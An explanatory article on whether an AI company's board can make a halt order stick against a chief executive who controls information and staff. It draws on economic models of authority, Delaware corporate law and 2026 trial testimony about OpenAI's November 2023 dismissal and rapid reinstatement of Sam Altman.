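# When a company's board can order a halt but an executive controls the AI project

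## What a board can order and what an executive controls

A board of directors holds the highest decision-making power in a company. It chooses the chief executive, who hires the staff and runs the business from day to day, and it can dismiss that person. At a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), the board or one of its committees can also issue a halt order, which is a vote that staff must stop training a model or must not release a finished one. The order may not stop anything, because the chief executive usually controls what directors know about the model and commands the people who would have to switch it off. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back in the post within days.

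*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A board has plenty of formal authority, but how much real authority it has depends mostly on who has the information.

### The board's levers

Boeing, OpenAI and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law is a sensible place to start. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a company's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let directors delegate. Most outside directors have other jobs and could not run the company themselves. Directors appoint officers, most importantly the chief executive, and leave ordinary decisions to them.

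The board keeps its power when it delegates management to executives. Directors normally act by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum, and a chief executive who also sits on the board has one vote among several. A majority can remove the chief executive unless the company's own rules provide otherwise. The board also approves the main financial and operating plans, so it can refuse to fund a new data centre or a large training run. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, explains that some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's approval.

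A board can also act through a committee, which may consist of a single director. Under the Delaware Code, a committee can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, except changing the bylaws and handling certain matters that must go to stockholders. But it has only the powers that the board's resolution or the bylaws give it, so a "safety committee" may be able to stop any project at one company but only give written advice at another.

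Directors also have a strong right to information. The law firm Morris James, in *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, a note on a 2016 case, calls it an "almost unlimited right" to the records that directors need for their duties. The note advises directors to ask for what the task requires, because a demand for "all communications" may sweep in routine daily exchanges. The right therefore works best for a director who already has some idea of what to look for. The Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Directors need that protection to serve, but it also makes the officers' account the easiest one to accept. Delaware's courts limit this reliance through the oversight duty, which requires directors to set up a reporting system for central risks and to act on its warnings.

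### What the executive holds

Most of the chief executive's advantages come with the job, and no statute lists them. The executive usually has a large say in the board's agenda, and the executive's staff write the papers that directors read before a meeting. When those papers arrive matters as much as what they contain. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved in the annual report usually end up rubber-stamping it. Directors who receive a safety paper a few days before a model's launch are in much the same position.

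The staff also give the executive an advantage. The executive hired many of the senior people and influences their pay and promotion, and their shares may be worth more if the current strategy continues. They also have access to the systems, while a typical outside director has no account on the computing cluster and has to ask somebody whether a training run has stopped. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project to build AI with broadly human-level abilities, addresses this gap in the project's design. Its board would have the same access to data centres, information and personnel as contractors on the site, and one designated contact would carry out a pause instruction when technical staff asked for it. That is much more access than a company director gets from the right to inspect records.

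The executive also knows the investors and suppliers, having negotiated with them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. If a board orders a halt at a company with obligations on that scale, the company will quickly have to discuss it with its backers, who already deal with the executive.

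### Who decides when only one side knows

Aghion and Tirole build a small model of this imbalance, and their first example of the relationship it describes is a board and its management. The company can carry out one project or none. The possible projects all look alike at first, and each side spends effort to find out what they are worth. The board succeeds with probability E and the executive with probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best. If only the executive is informed, the executive proposes a favourite and the board approves it. If neither is informed, the company carries out no project.

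Suppose E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, which seems a fair guess for part-time directors facing a full-time executive with a research staff.

| Who knows the facts | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The board, with or without the executive | 0.2 | The board's choice |
| Only the executive | (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72 | The executive's proposal passes |
| Neither | (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08 | No project |

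The executive has no formal right to decide any case but in effect decides 72% of them. The board could refuse every time, but it approves because the executive's preferred option still has some value to it, and an uninformed choice of its own might be much worse.

The value to the board of the executive's favourite project depends on how closely their interests align. Let B be the value to the board of its own best project and αB the value to the board of the executive's favourite, with α between 0 and 1. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the board can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB. This is about 0.85B when α = 0.9 but only about 0.42B when α = 0.3. The executive decides 72% of cases at either value of α, and the number of overruled proposals would also be the same.

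A board with a less trustworthy executive has reason to investigate more closely. In the model, the benefit of a little more knowledge is (1 − αe)B, which is 0.19B when α = 0.9 and 0.73B when α = 0.3. If the board with α = 0.3 raised E to 0.6, the executive's share would halve to 36%. It would probably fall further, since executives put less work into finding projects when they expect to lose more often.

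It is reassuring that distrust leads the board to scrutinise more, but divergence also affects the executive's behaviour. Suppose the executive could give the board something that makes its investigation easier. If the board then learns the facts, it picks its own favourite, which gives the executive a fraction β of the benefit that the executive's own favourite would bring. If the board stays ignorant, the executive gets the full benefit with probability e. The executive therefore gains from helping the board only when β is greater than e. In the worked example, the board's preferred course would have to give the executive more than 90% of the benefit of the executive's own. When the board's preferred course is to cancel the project, β could be close to zero. The executive therefore has the least reason to supply information when the board most needs it, and the outcome depends on whether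 directors can find things out without the executive's help.

### Why a stricter board may hear less

A later model, in Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), centres on the same worry. In the model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares information, he gets better advice, but the board is also better equipped to interfere. An independent board monitors harder, so the executive may tell it less.

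The working paper, by Adams and Ferreira (2005), gives the condition exactly. Let I be the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b the value the executive places on keeping control. Let V₀ be the uncertainty about the best project that remains if the executive keeps quiet, and V₁ the smaller uncertainty that remains if the executive shares what he knows and the board advises him. The executive shares when

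(V₀ − V₁) + I × V₁ × (V₁ − b) ≥ 0.

The first bracket is the gain from better advice. I × V₁ is the extra monitoring that sharing provokes. Each unit of monitoring brings the executive some benefit, because an informed board interferes more intelligently, but costs him b in lost control. Once b is larger than V₁, the second part is negative, and it becomes more negative as the board's independence (I) rises. V₀ is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the two sides' preferred projects lie 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, V₁ is about 0.016. An executive with b = 4 then tells even a fully independent board what he knows, while one with b = 8.5 stops sharing once the board's independence passes roughly 0.5. Doubling the value of control roughly halves the independence that the executive will tolerate before he stops sharing. This pattern is meaningful outside the model, although the units are not.

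In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders sometimes do best with a friendlier board, because the executive tells it more. But when the executive values control highly enough and directors have a reasonable chance of learning the facts by themselves, shareholders do better with a fully independent board, even though the executive tells it nothing. Adams and Ferreira also look at a separate supervisory board that monitors but gives no advice. An executive who values control highly tells such a board nothing, so it has to rely on what it can discover alone. They compare audit committees to boards of this type, and the comparison seems to carry over to a safety committee whose only job is to say no.

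Evidence from real companies does not settle how strong the effect is. In their survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach stress that a board's make-up and behaviour influence each other. A study that links independence to good or bad results may therefore reflect how the company chose those directors.

### The case for leaving the decision with the executive

Aghion and Tirole give good reasons for an owner to hand over formal authority. An executive whom the board cannot overrule works harder to learn the facts, because the executive can act on them. Suppose full delegation raised e from 0.9 to 0.95 in the worked example and left E at 0.2. If the board trusts its executive with good reason (α = 0.9), it would then expect 0.865B, slightly more than the 0.848B it gets by keeping the decision. With α = 0.3, it would expect about 0.30B from delegating, compared with 0.42B if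 it kept the decision.

In the model, delegation makes most sense when the work is so new that the principal has little experience of it, which fairly describes training a frontier AI model. It makes least sense when the decision matters greatly to the principal or the agent's interests diverge from the principal's, and that may describe the same training run. Even a conscientious board should also check less before approving a product that will soon be obsolete, because each week of checking uses up a larger share of the product's useful life.

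There is also a case for having one person answer for a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named individual accountable for every consequential choice, arguing that committees tend to dilute responsibility. This is a stronger argument for a single decision-maker than for the chief executive, since a safety officer with the power to stop a project would meet the requirement equally well.

The strongest argument on the executive's side is that a halt may be mistaken. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company that pauses while its rivals carry on may lose its lead and waste years of effort without reducing the danger to anyone. As a rough rule, a halt that does harm c and would avert a loss L with probability p is worth ordering when pL is greater than c. If the loss would be fifty times the harm done by the halt, p has to exceed 2%. Nobody can estimate p that finely for a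 new model, and directors get their estimate largely from the people whose project is at stake. An ill-informed board can therefore order a needless halt or fail to order a necessary one. Part of the answer is to make the early stages of a halt less disruptive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would let any member of staff who fears an imminent and extreme risk trigger an initial stop, and would require more senior approval for each longer pause.

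### What a halt order needs in order to work

Both models are about choosing projects, whereas a halt usually interrupts one that is already running. In the basic version of Aghion and Tirole's model, doing nothing causes no loss. They also sketch an extension in which the principal can stop operations after they have begun, but stopping causes a loss, so the principal steps in only when the stakes exceed it. For an AI company, the losses include idle hardware and the staff who leave. The company may also lose its chief executive. The management scholar Joseph Bower, whom Adams and Ferreira quote, thinks that formally outvoting a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" him, so directors who want to stop one training run may also have to decide who leads the company.

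The rule that an uninformed board approves the executive's project also fits poorly here. It holds because, in the basic model, the executive's preferred project is never worse for the board than no project, but a dangerous AI model could be far worse. Aghion and Tirole say in a footnote that where some projects would do real harm, the board can withhold approval until the executive produces evidence that rules them out. This works only if directors can verify the evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly requires technical teams to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, before training resumes.

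Adams and Ferreira's model assumes that the executive wants the board's advice. The head of an AI laboratory may think that outside directors can't teach him anything about training AI systems. In the model, an executive who values control and has nothing to gain from advice has no reason to tell a monitoring board anything. Adams and Ferreira also leave out contracts that would punish an executive for withholding information, partly because busy directors may not know what to ask for.

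Finally, in both models a decision by the party in control takes effect by itself, and the directors who made it remain on the board. In a real company, neither is guaranteed. Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon's older definition, in which a boss has authority only to the extent that the worker accepts it. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove directors without giving a reason, though companies whose directors serve staggered terms are an important exception.

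These gaps suggest four conditions for a halt power that works:

1. Directors learn of the danger in time to act on it.
2. Their power covers the stage at which the risk arises. A release veto, meaning a power to delay or block a model's release, may not reach its training or its internal deployment, which is the company's own use of the model before or without release.
3. Staff carry out the order, and directors can check that they have.
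4. The directors stay in office long enough to see the order hold.

The four conditions are this reference's own test and have no legal standing. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control similarly, as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. They add that a stop nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They say less about the fourth condition, which is the one share ownership affects most directly.

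AI companies' published safety policies do not show whether the conditions hold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. It found that the policies were unclear about who makes the final decision on steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit involvement. The scores cover only the written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

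## What OpenAI's directors were not told before November 2023

OpenAI's directors had more formal authority than most boards, yet by their own account they often did not know what the company was doing. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research organisation. Elon Musk, one of its founders, left the board in February 2018. Altman told a court that the remaining directors then approved a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The subsidiary was a capped-profit company, which meant that investors' returns were limited to a fixed maximum. Its term sheet urged investors to think of their money as a donation (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026).

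The nonprofit's board controlled this company. Its directors had a duty to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and they could put that mission ahead of investors' returns. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer website Quora. None of the three held equity in OpenAI.

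McCauley testified that she joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors, but that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping directors informed, Piedmont Exedra reports. The directors seem to have had nobody else to ask. Musk's lawyer asked Altman why the nonprofit had no full-time employees until shortly before Musk sued, and Altman answered that its wealth was in equity it could not readily sell.

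Most of the public evidence comes from the trial of that lawsuit in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk accuses Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, so his lawyers had a strong motive to present Altman as dishonest. Toner and McCauley, who testified by video deposition, had both voted to dismiss Altman. Altman said on the stand that he disagreed with the witnesses who called him deceptive. According to *I've seen Sam Altman in action plenty of times* (Council, 2026), he described "a breakdown in trust between me and the board" and a big difference of opinion. He often replied that he had not heard the testimony he was asked about, so press accounts contain few detailed answers to specific allegations.

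### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (South China Morning Post, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*). She repeated the claim under oath in 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. The episode led her to believe that Altman did not want to help directors oversee the company.

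Two other former directors backed her account under oath. McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, said the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that so large an event had happened without any communication to directors. Zilis's account calls for caution because she has four children with Musk and works for his company Neuralink, but it agrees with the accounts of two directors without such ties.

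The usual defence is that nobody expected ChatGPT to matter much. Staff considered it a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been able to use the underlying language model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. OpenAI's announcement was modest. In his statement, Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time of the podcast, did not dispute the facts and said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues.

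This defence is fairly good against a charge of concealment, since an executive who expects a minor release has little to hide. It is a weaker defence of how the board got its information. If executives told directors only about launches they considered important, the directors would not hear about a launch whose importance the executives underestimated, as they badly did in this case. A list of every planned public release, however small, would have avoided the problem.

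How unusual it was not to tell the board about the launch also depends on what the board normally discussed. Directors who regularly heard about minor product changes, or who had asked for product news, would have good reason to complain, more so than directors who met a few times a year to look at the finances. Press accounts of the trial describe testimony on the launch but no minutes or agendas that would show which description better fits OpenAI's board. The directors also bear some responsibility for what followed, because a majority could have adopted a rule on advance notice at the next meeting, and the reported testimony mentions no such rule.

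### The Startup Fund

Directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. His ownership meant that OpenAI's investors would receive none of the fund's profits. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the fund's size at $175 million. In her 2024 podcast interview, which was not under oath, Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. In her sworn deposition, McCauley said more generally that directors worried about undisclosed conflicts of interest.

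Altman answered this allegation under oath, and more specifically than any other. Lopatto and Field (2026), in the same series of trial updates, report that he denied ever receiving money from the fund. He said he was general partner, the party that legally controls a fund, only temporarily. He said he took the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced adverse tax consequences.

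Both accounts can be true. Altman was responding to the suspicion that he had profited, while Toner objected that he had not told the board. An unpaid position still matters to directors, because they have to decide which colleagues count as independent and who should stay out of a vote. OpenAI handled a different conflict of interest better. Altman and Brockman had invested in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and OpenAI was considering buying energy from it. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that the board knew about their interests and that neither man voted on the deal. Zilis still found the proposal "super out of left field", but she knew when she considered it that both men stood to gain.

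Altman says he fully disclosed his conflicts and withdrew from decisions where appropriate. Musk's lawyer also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the United States Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had an indirect interest through another company. A director's annual declaration of interests should include this kind of holding.

### What directors heard about safety reviews

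The allegations about safety reviews are the most relevant to a halt order. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review potentially risky models before release. OpenAI's directors relied heavily on Altman to learn of its decisions. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, and that they therefore could not judge how well those processes worked. Under oath, she testified that he had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products.

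According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If the account is right, a copy of the safety board's decision would have shown directors the error immediately. The article does not include a record of that decision, and Altman's reported testimony does not specifically address the claim.

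The same article reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Altman failed to tell the board. Toner said in her deposition that she learned Microsoft had released GPT-4 without approval, which was probably the same episode. The reported testimony does not establish when Altman himself found out. Whenever he found out, the episode is worrying for a board that may one day need to stop a model, because a partner company had put the model in front of users before the agreed check.

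The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, is the best documented and the most confusing. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. She asked Jason Kwon, whom she understood to be responsible for legal matters, and found that his account did not match Altman's. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that, to be safe, she made sure the safety board reviewed the model. Sutskever's sworn deposition of October 2025, published online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, connects this dispute to GPT-4 Turbo.

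Toner, however, testified in her deposition that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the committee's review, after Altman had told directors that it didn't need one. Her account might be consistent with the earlier one if the committee reviewed the model late or only in part. But Sutskever, who was also a director and wrote about the matter for the board, answered "I don't know" when asked nearly two years after the release whether the review, the company's main safety check, had taken place.

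David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, assumed a version of these events in which Altman had released the model without review and falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right as a matter of governance, since directors who tolerate a false report because nothing went wrong will have little basis for trusting the next one. Murati's testimony, however, contradicts part of Schizer's assumption.

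### How the evidence reached the directors

Murati first took her complaints to Altman. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she described "constant panic" over projects and goals and asked him to raise his concerns with her directly (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). This was a sensible first step for a grievance about management, but it let the person she was criticising decide whether the directors would hear about it. Murati later said under oath that her criticism was "completely management related", a narrower charge than the one Sutskever would make.

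Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. He then discussed them with the outside directors, and either D'Angelo or all three of them asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever produced a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, by disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He said he kept it from Altman because Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions with directors.

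RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors. His deposition differs somewhat. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but objected to the word "planning" because it had not been feasible. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and got one after several departures in quick succession. What the directors knew therefore depended on who else sat on the board. Sutskever had a vote and a legal right to company records throughout that year, but he thought it was useless to speak up.

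Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever heard one claim about Altman's earlier career from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He did not check it with Lightcap or speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and said it had not occurred to him to interview the people he named. In the memo he suggested that directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

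The directors also had evidence of their own. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman objected to the paper. McCauley testified that Altman then lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed. The outside directors could check this by comparing what he had told each of them. Altman denies deceiving them. Sutskever also disliked the paper. He called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said he had at one point supported removing Toner.

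Toner said in a podcast interview that earlier incidents had not led to action because Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for each one (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). After years of this, the four directors who dismissed him concluded that they could not believe what he told them. This reasoning can be sound. Suppose a director at first thinks honest confusion is ten times as likely as deliberate concealment, and that each incident is twice as likely under concealment as under confusion. Five separate incidents multiply the odds by 32, so concealment becomes about three times as likely as confusion.

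The calculation works only if the incidents are independent. Several screenshots from the same executive, selected by a colleague who already favoured dismissal, are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports. The ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund and the GPT-4 approvals matter more because the directors did not learn of them from the memo alone. They are also the incidents that records could have confirmed without anyone judging Altman's character.

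### What a regular reporting line would have shown

The outside directors saw little of the company between meetings. Sutskever said he had not often interacted with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. Toner lived in Washington for at least part of the time. Executives had better information, but they worked for Altman, so telling the directors was risky. A chief executive has even less reason to inform a board that might dismiss him than one that might only cancel a project, which is the case Aghion and Tirole model.

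Routine reports would have changed what the directors had to ask for. The table pairs each disputed event with a routine report that would have covered it.

| Event | Report | What directors would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | A monthly list of all planned public releases | The launch date in advance |
| Three GPT-4 features | The Deployment Safety Board's decisions, sent straight to directors | How many it had approved |
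| Microsoft's test in India | Immediate notice of any use without approval | The missing approval, once anyone at OpenAI knew of it |
| GPT-4 Turbo | A dated log of models reviewed | Whether the review had taken place before release |
| Startup Fund | A yearly declaration of every entity a director controls | Altman's role as general partner |
| Murati's complaints | Yearly private interviews with senior executives | Her concerns, perhaps a year earlier, if she chose to repeat them |

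Most of these reports would take a few hours a month to prepare. They would need to reach the directors without passing through Altman's office, and someone working for the board would need to read them and follow up. Directors could then have asked Altman about a discrepancy as soon as it appeared and checked his explanation against the record. This would also have been fairer to Altman, because he could easily have corrected an honest mistake about three approvals in the same week, when it would have been much easier to distinguish from a lie than a year later.

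Adams and Ferreira's warning about stricter boards still applies, but the board would lose less information here than in their model, because the safety committee's log would not depend on Altman's willingness to talk. Private interviews are less reliable, because executives will say little if they expect their comments to get back to the chief executive. Murati might have told the directors no more in 2022 than she did.

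Even a complete log can leave directors knowing little about danger. Toner testified that the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and she compared building AI models to alchemy because nobody has a clear-cut test for their safety. A complete record of its decisions would have shown directors which models had passed, but they would still have needed someone who could tell them how strongly a pass indicated that a model was safe.

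## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and is replaced

By the middle of November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors no longer believed what Altman told them. They had the legal power to dismiss him and did so on a Friday. By the following Wednesday, he was set to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, around noon in San Francisco, the directors told Altman of his dismissal on a video call, with five to ten minutes' notice. Sutskever then called Brockman, who lost his place as chairman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Axios reported that Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did. Other investors had no notice.

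OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. The announcement gave no examples. The directors named Murati interim chief executive and said they expected "a seamless transition". They also expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. Three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft at first went along with the change, saying that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

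On Saturday, investors including Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital pushed for Altman's return, according to Bloomberg News. The Verge reported that the directors agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, the directors' own interim chief executive, wanted to rehire both men, and she, Kwon and Lightcap were pressing for a new board. The directors looked for someone else to run the company. They also met its rival Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Sutskever confirmed this in court in 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was "not excited" about the idea, and Anthropic's chief executive,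 Dario Amodei, turned it down. Two technology executives reportedly refused the chief executive job before the directors gave it to Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees responded by announcing their resignations.

On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day, employees published a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of the 770 employees, about 97%, signed it. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

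The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. OpenAI later gave that date for its decision to rehire Altman, although many accounts date his reinstatement to the 22nd. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, chaired the new board. Its other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. A week later, Altman and Taylor confirmed these terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

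Nobody seriously disputes that the vote was valid. The directors lost because other people had several separate ways to make it very hard for them to stand by the decision.

### The employees' share sale

When the board voted, OpenAI's employees were expecting to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, an offer to buy shares from existing holders, that valued the company at $86 billion. Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so a tender offer is one of the few chances to sell them. At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of OpenAI held shares worth $860,000.

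The Information reported that the dismissal put this sale at risk, along with a possible second one for early investors. Several investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Each day of uncertainty made Thrive less likely to pay the agreed price, and bringing Altman back was the quickest way to end it. Every employee who held shares therefore had a financial reason to want the directors to reinstate him quickly, whatever they thought of him. The sale went ahead after his return.

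The outside directors held no equity, and OpenAI cited this as a sign of their independence when it announced the dismissal. Having no equity freed them to consider the mission without worrying about the share price. But it also meant that staff would bear a large financial loss from a decision that cost the directors nothing, which made it awkward for the directors to ask them for patience. The directors could have asked Thrive beforehand to honour its offer under a new chief executive, but they would then have had to tell an investor close to the company what they were planning.

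Employees did not necessarily sign the letter for money, since those who cared mainly about the research also wanted OpenAI to survive. But a board that orders an expensive halt while a share sale is pending should expect employees to have the same financial incentive to oppose it.

### Microsoft's computers and licence

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but OpenAI depended on it for money and computing power. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes a 2022 email from the trial in which Nadella complained that it made no sense for Microsoft to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". He wanted a new agreement that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's technical know-how.

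When the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. It would still have needed people to build the next model, and it offered to hire Altman's team. The licence, the offer and Microsoft's computing centres together gave it a plausible way to carry on the work without the nonprofit's directors. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) describes the computing power as a bargaining chip that Nadella moved quickly to use.

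Nadella gave a milder account at the trial, where he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI and get a clear explanation from the board, and had prepared to hire its staff if necessary. This is believable, since Microsoft had sold its customers products that relied on OpenAI. But a public offer to hire a company's staff puts pressure on its board, whether or not that is the intent. Nadella also acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors to serve if Altman returned. According to WIRED, they vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

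Microsoft's offer also changed what the directors could achieve by standing firm. The rough rule for a halt is pL > c, meaning that the chance of averting a loss times the size of the loss must exceed the harm the halt does. This holds only if the dangerous work stops. If the staff can continue it at another company, only part of the danger goes away. When a share s of the work continues elsewhere, the test becomes p(1 − s)L > c. For a loss fifty times the harm of the halt, the threshold for p rises from 2% to 20% if nine-tenths of the work continues at Microsoft. The directors had not ordered a halt in November 2023, but any later board that does so has to make this calculation.

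### A staff that could leave together

The letter turned hundreds of individual grievances into a threat to the company's existence, because a company can usually replace one unhappy researcher but not 97% of its employees.

Microsoft's offer made the threat easier to organise. In an invented example, an employee's shares are worth $1 million if everyone stays and lose value in proportion to the number of colleagues who leave. Moving to Microsoft would bring $400,000 in new shares, so the employee gains by moving if more than 60% of colleagues are expected to leave. Without the offer, the employee would have no financial reason to leave until the old shares were nearly worthless. Once 97% of colleagues have said they will go, the employee can expect the old shares to be worth only $30,000, and has a financial reason to join them even if he or she agrees with the board.

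Employees also gave up much less by signing than they would have by leaving. If the board gave in, they would keep their jobs and shares and see Altman return, which is what happened. Altman wrote on his return that OpenAI "didn't lose a single employee", which makes sense only if he wasn't counting people like Pachocki, who resigned and came back. Because the board gave in, nobody knows how many of the 745 signatories would have gone to Microsoft, and the directors could have found out only by risking the company.

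The number of signatures is also an uncertain guide to what employees believed. Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that many of them feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. A public letter lets colleagues and managers see who has not signed, and the pressure to sign increases as the list gets longer. Altman might also have won a large majority in a secret ballot, but the last few hundred signatures are much weaker evidence of this than the first few hundred.

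### Four directors and one change of mind

The board could dismiss Altman only because it had shrunk. Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd had left earlier in 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six. A dismissal now needed four votes instead of five, and exactly four directors wanted it.

If Sutskever had voted the other way, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman left the board, and only three still defended the decision once Sutskever signed the letter. If one more had changed sides, the board would have been deadlocked and unable to appoint a chief executive or fill an empty seat.

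Anyone who wanted the decision reversed therefore had only a few people to persuade. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Robison summarises, Toner said an OpenAI lawyer had pressured her to resign. The lawyer warned that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duty, her legal duty to act in the organisation's interests, if she did not resign at once. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. She replied that even the destruction of OpenAI might "align with the mission". Her remark follows fairly directly from a structure in which directors owe their duty to a charitable purpose and not to the company's survival, though many people took it as proof of fanaticism. The position was hard for three people to hold while investors were considering legal action.

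Sutskever decided he could not stand by the vote to dismiss Altman. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified in May 2026, Calcalist reports. According to Reuters, he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and the staff. He may have learned how much harm the decision would do only when it was too late to prepare.

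His testimony does not suggest that he had changed his mind about Altman's conduct. He said he had supported the dismissal because an environment in which executives lack correct information does not help anyone reach a "grand goal". He had instead revised his estimate of the damage the dismissal would do. He also had a lot of money to lose. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, although the reports do not give its value in 2023. But money does not fully explain his reversal, because his original vote also put his shares at risk.

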